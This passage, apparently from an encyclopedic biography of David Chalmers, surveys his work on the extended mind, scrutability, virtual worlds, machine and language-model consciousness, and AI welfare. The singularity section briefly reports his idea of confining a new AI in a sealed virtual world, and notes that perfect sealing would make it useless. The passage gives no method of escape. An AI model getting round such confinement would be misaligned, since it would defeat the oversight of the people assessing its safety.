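The figures describe analytic philosophy more than philosophy as a whole. Four in five respondents called themselves analytic philosophers, and Bourget and Chalmers left out non-Western traditions because they could not find questions that enough people would recognise. More than three-quarters of those invited did not complete the survey. Philosophers seem to rarely change their minds. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points, while support for the possibility of zombies rose by about three.

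### The extended mind

The extended mind thesis, which about half of those surveyed in 2020 accepted, dates from Chalmers's time in St. Louis with Andy Clark. Clark wrote the first draft of the paper alone, and Chalmers covered it with handwritten comments. Many drafts later, it appeared in the journal *Analysis* with Clark's name first and a footnote explaining that the authors are listed in order of their degree of belief in the thesis.

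*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in one's head takes about 1,000, so players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a chip in the brain did the rotating, nobody would hesitate to call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that it is arbitrary to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Philosophers call this the parity principle: a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside.

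They then apply the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed the museum was there, even if everything inside his skin had been the same.

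This does not turn every book on a person's shelves into part of that person's memory. Otto's notebook has four features that make it count:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth test, since people may pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these tests for most people. Chalmers's NYU colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false when they wrote the paper and has since become true, thanks to smartphones.

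The best-known objection is that the argument mistakes a cause of thinking for a part of it. Adams and Aizawa call this mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy". *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with their joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also give the example of a nerve, which is closely connected to a muscle and makes it contract, but is not part of the muscle. In the same way, they argue, Otto's constant use of his notebook does not make the notebook part of his mind.

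In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* (2019), Chalmers replies that he and Clark never reasoned from close connection alone, but relied on the parity principle, which says that the notebook counts because it plays the role that memory plays. This answers the charge of fallacy but leaves open whether the role is the same. Adams and Aizawa think it is not, because they see no sign that combinations of brains and tools follow the laws psychologists have found for how human memory stores and recalls things. They also argue that the words in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts do not depend on anyone's agreement. Chalmers answers that a creature whose memory followed different laws could still have beliefs, and that stored memories also get their meaning from elsewhere, through their connection with conscious states.

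Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis against Adams and Aizawa. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory are alike if their role is described coarsely, as storing information and guiding action, but they differ in details that interest a psychologist of memory. Clark and Chalmers need the coarse description to be the one that matters for belief. The way people explain each other's actions gives them some support, since thinking that the museum was on 53rd Street explains why Otto went there as well as it explains why Inga did.

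Chalmers takes another objection more seriously, a version of which he recalls hearing from the philosopher Philip Pettit when he first presented the paper in 1995. On this view, the mind is whatever lies between perception and action. Otto has to read his notebook, so the notebook lies outside his mind. This explains why even critics such as Adams and Aizawa accept the case of Diva, an imagined patient whose damaged brain works together with a silicon circuit outside her head. Diva does not have to look at the circuit to use it.

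Diva's case led Chalmers to restate the thesis. The philosopher Katalin Farkas had objected that the original wording was too weak to be interesting, because it covered cases like Diva's, which opponents already accept. In Chalmers's new wording, things outside a person can be parts of that person's mind *through* perception and action, which covers Otto and leaves out Diva. This conflicts directly with the view that the mind lies between perception and action. Chalmers would give up that boundary, even if it meant revising how people ordinarily think of the mind, because Otto's notes explain his behaviour much as beliefs do. But he does not regard the objection as refuted, and has said he has some doubts about whether the thesis is true.

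He and Clark make no such claim about experience. Their argument about Otto treats a belief as whatever plays a certain role, and Chalmers argues that there is a hard problem because experience is more than playing a role.

### Constructing the World

Chalmers spent much of the 2000s trying to connect his views on meaning, knowledge and the structure of reality. He presented the result in six John Locke Lectures at Oxford in May 2010 and then in the book *Constructing the World* (2012).

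The book begins with a thought experiment from 1814, in which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole past and future from the position of every particle and all the forces of nature. Chalmers asks what such an intellect would have to know to work out *every* truth, including truths about money, history or who is in love. According to his scrutability thesis, an ideal reasoner who knew a limited stock of basic truths could work out all the others a priori, that is, by reasoning alone.

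The stock he proposes has four parts:

- **Physical truths**, about particles, fields and the laws that govern them.
- **Truths about experience**, which Chalmers thinks do not follow from the physical ones. A materialist who disagreed could leave them out.
- **Truths about one's own position**, such as "I am this person" and "it is now this time". A complete map of the universe does not include an arrow marked "you are here".
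- **A "that's all" truth**, which says that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths require. Without it the reasoner could never rule out an extra ghost that affects nothing.

Chalmers's title echoes the German title of a 1928 book in which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap attempted something similar. Carnap wanted to define every concept in terms of a few basic ones, and most philosophers think he failed. Chalmers does without definitions. Philosophers have argued for decades over how to define knowledge, and in the 2020 survey no approach won as much as a third of the answers. Yet someone who hears a case described in enough detail can usually judge whether the person in it knows something. Likewise, a reasoner who knew where every molecule was, and what it is like to see a lake and drink from it, could conclude that there is water in the lake without having defined "water".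 For Chalmers, grasping a word's primary intension means being able to apply the word to a fully described world in this way.

One objection comes from W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that no statement is safe from revision. Physicists have given up principles of geometry that once looked certain, and people might one day have reason to give up any principle. If so, nothing is a priori, and the ideal reasoner's conclusions could always turn out wrong.

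Chalmers has two answers. The first is that the reasoner can include all the evidence at the start. If she needs some observation to get from the basic truths to a conclusion, she can work out, without making the observation, that *if* the basic truths and that observation hold, then the conclusion does. The second is that people sometimes give up a sentence only because they have changed what it means. Someone might stop saying "all bachelors are unmarried" because she now uses "bachelor" to mean something else. To detect this, Chalmers asks what she would have said beforehand about the new evidence. If she would have kept the sentence on the supposition that the evidence would turn up, but drops it when it does, then either she has reasoned badly or her meaning has changed.

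These replies show that the mere possibility of revision does not refute the thesis. However, they assume that there are right answers about what follows from a given body of evidence and that those answers do not depend on experience, which a follower of Quine would deny.

### Virtual worlds

If one description of the world settles every truth, what the world ultimately consists of may matter less than it seems. Chalmers had been giving talks on this idea since 2002, and in 2003 he published "The Matrix as Metaphysics" on the website of the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a computer simulation without knowing it. Philosophers usually treat such a story as a threat to knowledge, reasoning that if we are in a simulation, there are no tables or trees and nearly everything we believe is false.

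Chalmers argues that nearly everything we believe would still be true if we had spent our whole lives in a simulation. He breaks this idea into three claims: someone created the physical world, physical processes consist of computation at a deeper level, and our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it. Each claim would be surprising, but none implies that there are no tables. People went on believing in tables after physicists found that solid tables are mostly empty space. If physicists discovered that particles consist of bits, people could still believe in tables, and would have learned what tables are made of.

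He also argues that for someone who has spent their whole life in a simulation, the word "table" has only ever applied to digital objects, so "there is a table here" is true if the right digital object is present. If someone was kidnapped and put into a simulation last night, her words still refer to the things she grew up with, so many of her new beliefs are false.

The argument depends on a view about space that Chalmers defended in "Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism" (2018). A simulated table that seems two metres wide does not take up two metres inside the computer. The belief that it is two metres wide can be true only if being that wide consists in playing a certain role in a pattern of causes and effects, a role that something inside a computer can also play. Anyone who thinks space is more than such a pattern can hold that people in a simulation are badly wrong about the shapes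 and distances around them.

In "The Virtual and the Real" (2017) and the book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers extended the argument to headset-based virtual reality. He planned *Reality+* both as an introduction to the great problems of philosophy through technology and as a serious work in its own right. He holds that virtual objects are real digital objects, data structures in a computer that have real effects on one another and on the user. The user need not be under an illusion, because an experienced user can see virtual things *as* virtual, just as a driver used to mirrors does not see the car in the mirror as being in front of her. Chalmers grants that a virtual kitten is not a kitten, but he holds that a virtual calculator is a calculator.

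Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman answered him in "Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?" (2019). They accept that the data structures exist but deny that these are the objects the user encounters. In their view, the data are like the plastic of a doll, which is real but is a baby only in the child's game. A player who kills a dragon changes some real data, but she kills something only in the fiction.

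This fits dragons well, but is less suited to a meeting in virtual reality, where people really talk, quarrel and make agreements, and need not be pretending to do anything. It is also hard to apply to a lifelong simulation, whose inhabitants have never played make-believe.

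## New York: the NYU center, AI, offices and honours

Chalmers settled full time at New York University (NYU) in 2014 and became University Professor there a year later. Since then, artificial intelligence has taken up a growing share of his work. In his CV, Chalmers lists a course called "Minds and Machines" seven times between 2016 and 2024, and in 2025 he taught the philosophy of AI with Michael Strevens.

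### The center and its grants

Chalmers and Ned Block, both professors of philosophy and neural science, direct the NYU Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness. The center hosts postdoctoral fellows, workshops and public debates. In 2017, for example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus debated whether AI needs more built-in structure. The center's *Past Events* page also lists conferences on the ethics of AI (2016), animal consciousness (2017) and infant consciousness (2025).

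Chalmers and Block have shared several research grants. The largest, $3.21 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for 2021–24, paid for a test of two kinds of theory. According to first-order theories, a person sees red consciously if her brain represents red in the right way. According to higher-order theories, her brain must also represent the fact that she is seeing red. The project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of rival theories design experiments together and commit in advance to different predictions. Two newer grants, of $500,000 for 2025–27 and $300,000 for 2026–27, support work on artificial consciousness by Chalmers, Block and the philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira.

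### The bet with Christof Koch

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that scientists would find the neural correlates of consciousness within 25 years. A neural correlate is the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a particular experience, such as seeing a face. Koch recalls in Scientific American that he would win only if someone had discovered and described these correlates "unambiguously" by June 2023.

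They settled the bet that month, when the center hosted the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in New York. Researchers there presented results from a test of two competing theories. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Global neuronal workspace theory is a brain-based version of Baars's idea that conscious contents are those available throughout the brain. The results counted against a central role for the prefrontal cortex in experience, but they were inconsistent about which brain areas were responsible, and neither theory won. Koch conceded and gave Chalmers the wine.

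The bet was about how far neuroscience would get by a deadline, and it did not test the hard problem or dualism. Chalmers, like Koch, expects neural correlates to exist, because he thinks laws of nature tie experience to the brain. If Koch had won, people could still have asked why those brain events come with experience. Koch's loss also does not show that the correlates cannot be found.

### Replacing a brain with chips

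Chalmers's main argument that a machine could be conscious dates from 1995, a few years after his papers on neural networks. It appeared in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia", where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument starts by supposing the opposite of what he wants to show:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with exactly the same functional organisation, would have no experience.
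2. Surgeons could turn the original brain into the copy by replacing its neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. The patient would behave and talk in the same way throughout.
3. Her experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which Chalmers finds very implausible.
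4. If it faded gradually, there would be a stage at which she experienced only a dull pink when she looked at a bright red shirt. She would still sincerely say that she saw bright red. She would be thinking clearly, yet she would be wrong about almost everything she was experiencing.
5. Chalmers finds this implausible too. He concludes that her experience would not fade, so the silicon copy would be conscious.

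A variant, "dancing qualia", adds a switch that alternates between a piece of the brain and a silicon substitute. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colours the patient sees without her noticing. Both arguments support Chalmers's proposed law that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Because he proposes it only as a law of nature, zombies remain conceivable.

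The problem with step 4 is that the patient's silence is no evidence that her experience is unchanged. The chips keep her judgements the same by design, so she would not notice a change even if there were one. Chalmers has to rely on the idea that a clear-thinking person could not be so wrong about her own experience, but the evidence for that idea so far comes only from people with brains made of neurons. Someone who thinks that biology matters can reply that a half-silicon brain is just the kind of case in which it would fail.

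Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain. It removes one reason for denying that a computer could be conscious, but does not show that a chatbot, which is organised very differently, is conscious. Most research on conscious AI is based on a broader view, computational functionalism, which holds that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites Chalmers's work from 1995 for this view.

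### The singularity

In October 2009 Chalmers spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York, and in 2010 he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers broke this argument into three steps: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves; this will lead to AI that is more intelligent than they are; and repeated improvements will lead to AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He accepted that a disaster, or a decision to stop, could prevent any of this.

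He pointed out that the argument works only if each gain in intelligence brings a similar gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains shrink at each step, progress may level off. He also considered keeping a new AI in a sealed virtual world until people knew whether it was safe, but a perfectly sealed world would be useless because nobody could observe what happened in it. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, and Chalmers replied to them.

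### Could a language model be conscious?

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's language model LaMDA 2 was sentient. Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chalmers discussed whether such models could be sentient in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The *Boston Review* published an edited version of the talk in August 2023.

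In that version, *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) first looks for evidence that language models are conscious. Lemoine had relied on LaMDA's own statements that it was conscious. Chalmers gives these little weight, because models learn from text in which people discuss their consciousness, and because the answers change easily with the wording of the question. When someone asked GPT-3 Lemoine's leading question with "not" added, it often agreed that it was not sentient. Chalmers takes the models' generality more seriously. They can write code, compose poetry and give advice, and many researchers regard the use of information across different tasks as a sign of consciousness.

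He then considers six things that consciousness might require and that the models of 2022 seemed to lack:

| Possible requirement | Why language models may lack it | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | They run on silicon | What matters is how the parts are connected |
| Senses and a body | They receive only text | Some kinds of thought may not need senses, and some models already process images or control robots |
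| Models of the world and of themselves | They learn only to predict text | Good prediction may require a model of the world; a network trained on moves in the board game Othello seems to have built one of the board |
| Recurrent processing, or feedback loops | Signals in most models flow almost entirely one way | The model's output goes back in as input, and other designs have more feedback |
| Global workspace | They have no central clearing-house for information | Some models that combine text, images and sound have something similar |
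| Unified agency | They can play many different characters | Developers could train a model to be a single character |

Chalmers considers the last three the strongest objections to consciousness in the models of the time. He suggests that someone with mainstream views might give each of the six at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. A system that lacks all six can be conscious only if none of them is necessary. If the six were independent, the chance of that would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. They are not independent, which raises the figure, and there may be requirements nobody has thought of, which lowers it. He settles on a chance of "somewhere under 10 percent" that such a system is conscious.

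He gives future systems a higher chance of being conscious. He thinks it reasonable to give a chance of over 50% that developers will build sophisticated systems with senses, a body, a workspace and the other non-biological features within a decade of his late 2022 talk. He also thinks it reasonable to give a chance of 50% or more that such systems would be conscious. Together, these estimates imply at least a 25% chance of conscious AI within that decade. In an afterword written in July 2023, he said that progress had been faster than expected and that his predictions might be "somewhat conservative".

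Chalmers warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously and says his own views would make them somewhat higher. The numbers are most useful for showing how much depends on a system's features. The figure of under 10% applies to a text-only model like GPT-3. By the same reasoning, it would be too low for a model that had acquired several of the missing features.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 39% did so for future systems. *AI and Consciousness* reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, a quarter of whom expected conscious AI within ten years.

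### The presidential address: can anything think without senses?

Chalmers discussed at length whether thought requires senses in his presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body for philosophers in the United States. Each of the APA's three divisions elects a president for a one-year term, and the president gives an address at the division's annual meeting. Chalmers held the office in 2022–23 and gave his address, "Can a Large Language Model Think?", on 6 January 2023. He published it in 2024 as *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, which his CV lists as "Does Thinking Require Sensory Grounding?"

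He challenges an argument with two premises: language models have no senses, and nothing can think without ever having had senses. LeCun and the psychologist Brenden Lake, among others, have defended views of this kind. Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise, by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images. He takes inspiration from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created floating in the air who could not see anything or feel his limbs, but would still know that he existed.

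A pure thinker might begin with arithmetic, working out simple sums and later proving that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that since we can conceive of this, we should accept that it is possible unless someone finds a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons. Some psychologists, for example, think that people build their concepts out of sensory experience, but this is much more plausible for "red" than for "two". Similarly, his own work with Clark suggests only that *some* thinking depends on tools in the environment.

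A pure thinker could think "I exist" and speculate about the causes of its thoughts. It could not fully grasp what red is, and it could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because it would have no connection to him. If it could read and write, it could pick up the name "Obama" from text, much as people learn about strangers from newspapers, and use the name to think about him. It would still understand "red" only partially.

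Chalmers's rule here is more cautious than the one in his zombie argument, since it allows a discovery about the nature of thought to overturn the conclusion. He leaves open whether language models think, and argues only that a lack of senses does not prevent them from thinking. In March 2023 the center held a debate on the same question, followed by a conference on the philosophy of deep learning. LeCun and Lake were among the speakers.

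### AI welfare and signs of consciousness

Chalmers has also contributed to two large joint works on AI. One is "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), a report led by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, on which he is the last of ten authors. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or able to robustly set and pursue their own goals, and that either capacity might make their treatment matter morally. It does not claim that any existing system has reached this point. The report recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, start checking their systems for signs of these capacities, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

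"Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems" (2025), led by Patrick Butlin and Long, takes leading scientific theories of consciousness and derives from each a list of features to look for in AI systems, such as feedback loops or a global workspace. According to the paper, the more of these features a system has, the more seriously people should take the possibility that it is conscious. Researchers can use this method to look inside a system without relying on what it says about itself or first agreeing on a theory. However, the method assumes computational functionalism, so someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body has no reason to accept the results.

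### What are people talking to?

Chalmers tries to say what chatbot users seem to be talking to in a paper that was in circulation by December 2025 and in talks with the same title, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In the abstract for a talk on 7 May 2026, he describes these systems as "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires" (Chalmers, 2026).

A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as having the corresponding belief. If a chatbot recommends an umbrella, says that rain is coming and advises against a picnic, it quasi-believes that it will rain. The term lets people discuss what a chatbot will do, and why, without first settling whether it is conscious or really believes anything.

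*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists Chalmers's candidates for what has the quasi-beliefs. One is the model itself, such as GPT-4o, but a single model holds a huge number of conversations at once and may quasi-believe that the user is a doctor in one and a child in another. Another is the hardware, but the same machine can serve many users, and a company's servers can pass a single conversation from one machine to another between replies. Chalmers concludes that people talk to a virtual entity, which exists through whatever hardware is running it and is held together by a conversation's memory. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which an operation separates office workers' memories of work from their memories of home, so that two characters seem to share one body.

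Congdon objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, and that the search for the physical thing behind the conversation leads to a dead end. The first objection is fair in that the question is still open, but Chalmers introduced quasi-beliefs so that philosophers could work on other questions before answering it.

A more direct difficulty comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that because several models or machines may take part in a single conversation, there is no lasting mind behind the character the user seems to meet. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him. Chalmers's proposal also gives a partial answer, since the memory of the conversation can continue while the hardware changes. That would give the user one lasting thing to talk to, though it would not show that the thing has a mind.

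### A disagreement with his co-director

In October 2026 *Nature* published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Chalmers's co-director Ned Block, and Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory. As their title suggests, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) are much more sceptical of AI consciousness than Chalmers. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, quotes their conclusion that AI running on silicon "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets. They want researchers to assume by default that AI is not conscious, and worry that concern for AI could draw attention away from the welfare of people and animals.

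According to Fleming, they argue that intelligence and consciousness are different, that computational functionalism is open to challenge, and that some theories make consciousness depend on what a system is made of. Seth defends a theory of the last kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness depends on being a living organism. Even so, he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

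Fleming objects to the way they separate intelligence from consciousness. They count anything a system does as intelligence, so no measurable ability would count as evidence of consciousness. This rules out AI consciousness before anyone runs an experiment. Research on people has progressed by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has linked consciousness to functions such as monitoring one's own thoughts. Fleming thinks scientists should study the same functions in machines.

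Chalmers agrees with Seth, Block and Tononi that intelligence is not consciousness, and his hard problem depends on a similar distinction. He also thought it unlikely that the language models of 2022 were conscious. The main disagreement is about whether silicon systems could be conscious. In his 2023 paper he mentions Block's view that consciousness needs a kind of electrochemical processing that chips lack, and says he has argued that such views are "biological chauvinism". His case rests largely on the fading qualia argument, which is weakest against someone who already thinks biology matters. Neither side has an experiment that could settle the question, since a silicon copy of a brain would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

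### Offices and honours

Chalmers received several of his honours for work that crosses between philosophy and the sciences. He won the APA's Barwise Prize and returned to the extended mind in his prize lecture. In June 2026 the university in Bochum, Germany, held a conference for the thirtieth anniversary of *The Conscious Mind*.

| Year | Honour or office | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Stanton Prize, Society for Philosophy and Psychology | Work by a younger scholar that joins philosophy and psychology |
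| 2006 | Fellow, Australian Academy of the Humanities | Distinction in the humanities |
| 2006–07 | President, Australasian Association of Philosophy | Elected office in the region's professional body |
| 2008 | Barwise Prize, APA | Sustained contributions to philosophy and computing |
| 2013 | Fellow, American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Distinction in scholarship, the arts or public life |
| 2015 | Jean Nicod Prize, Paris | Leading work on the philosophy of mind or cognitive science |
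| 2022–23 | President, APA Eastern Division | One-year elected office |
| 2024 | International Fellow, British Academy | Distinction in the humanities or social sciences by a scholar outside the United Kingdom |
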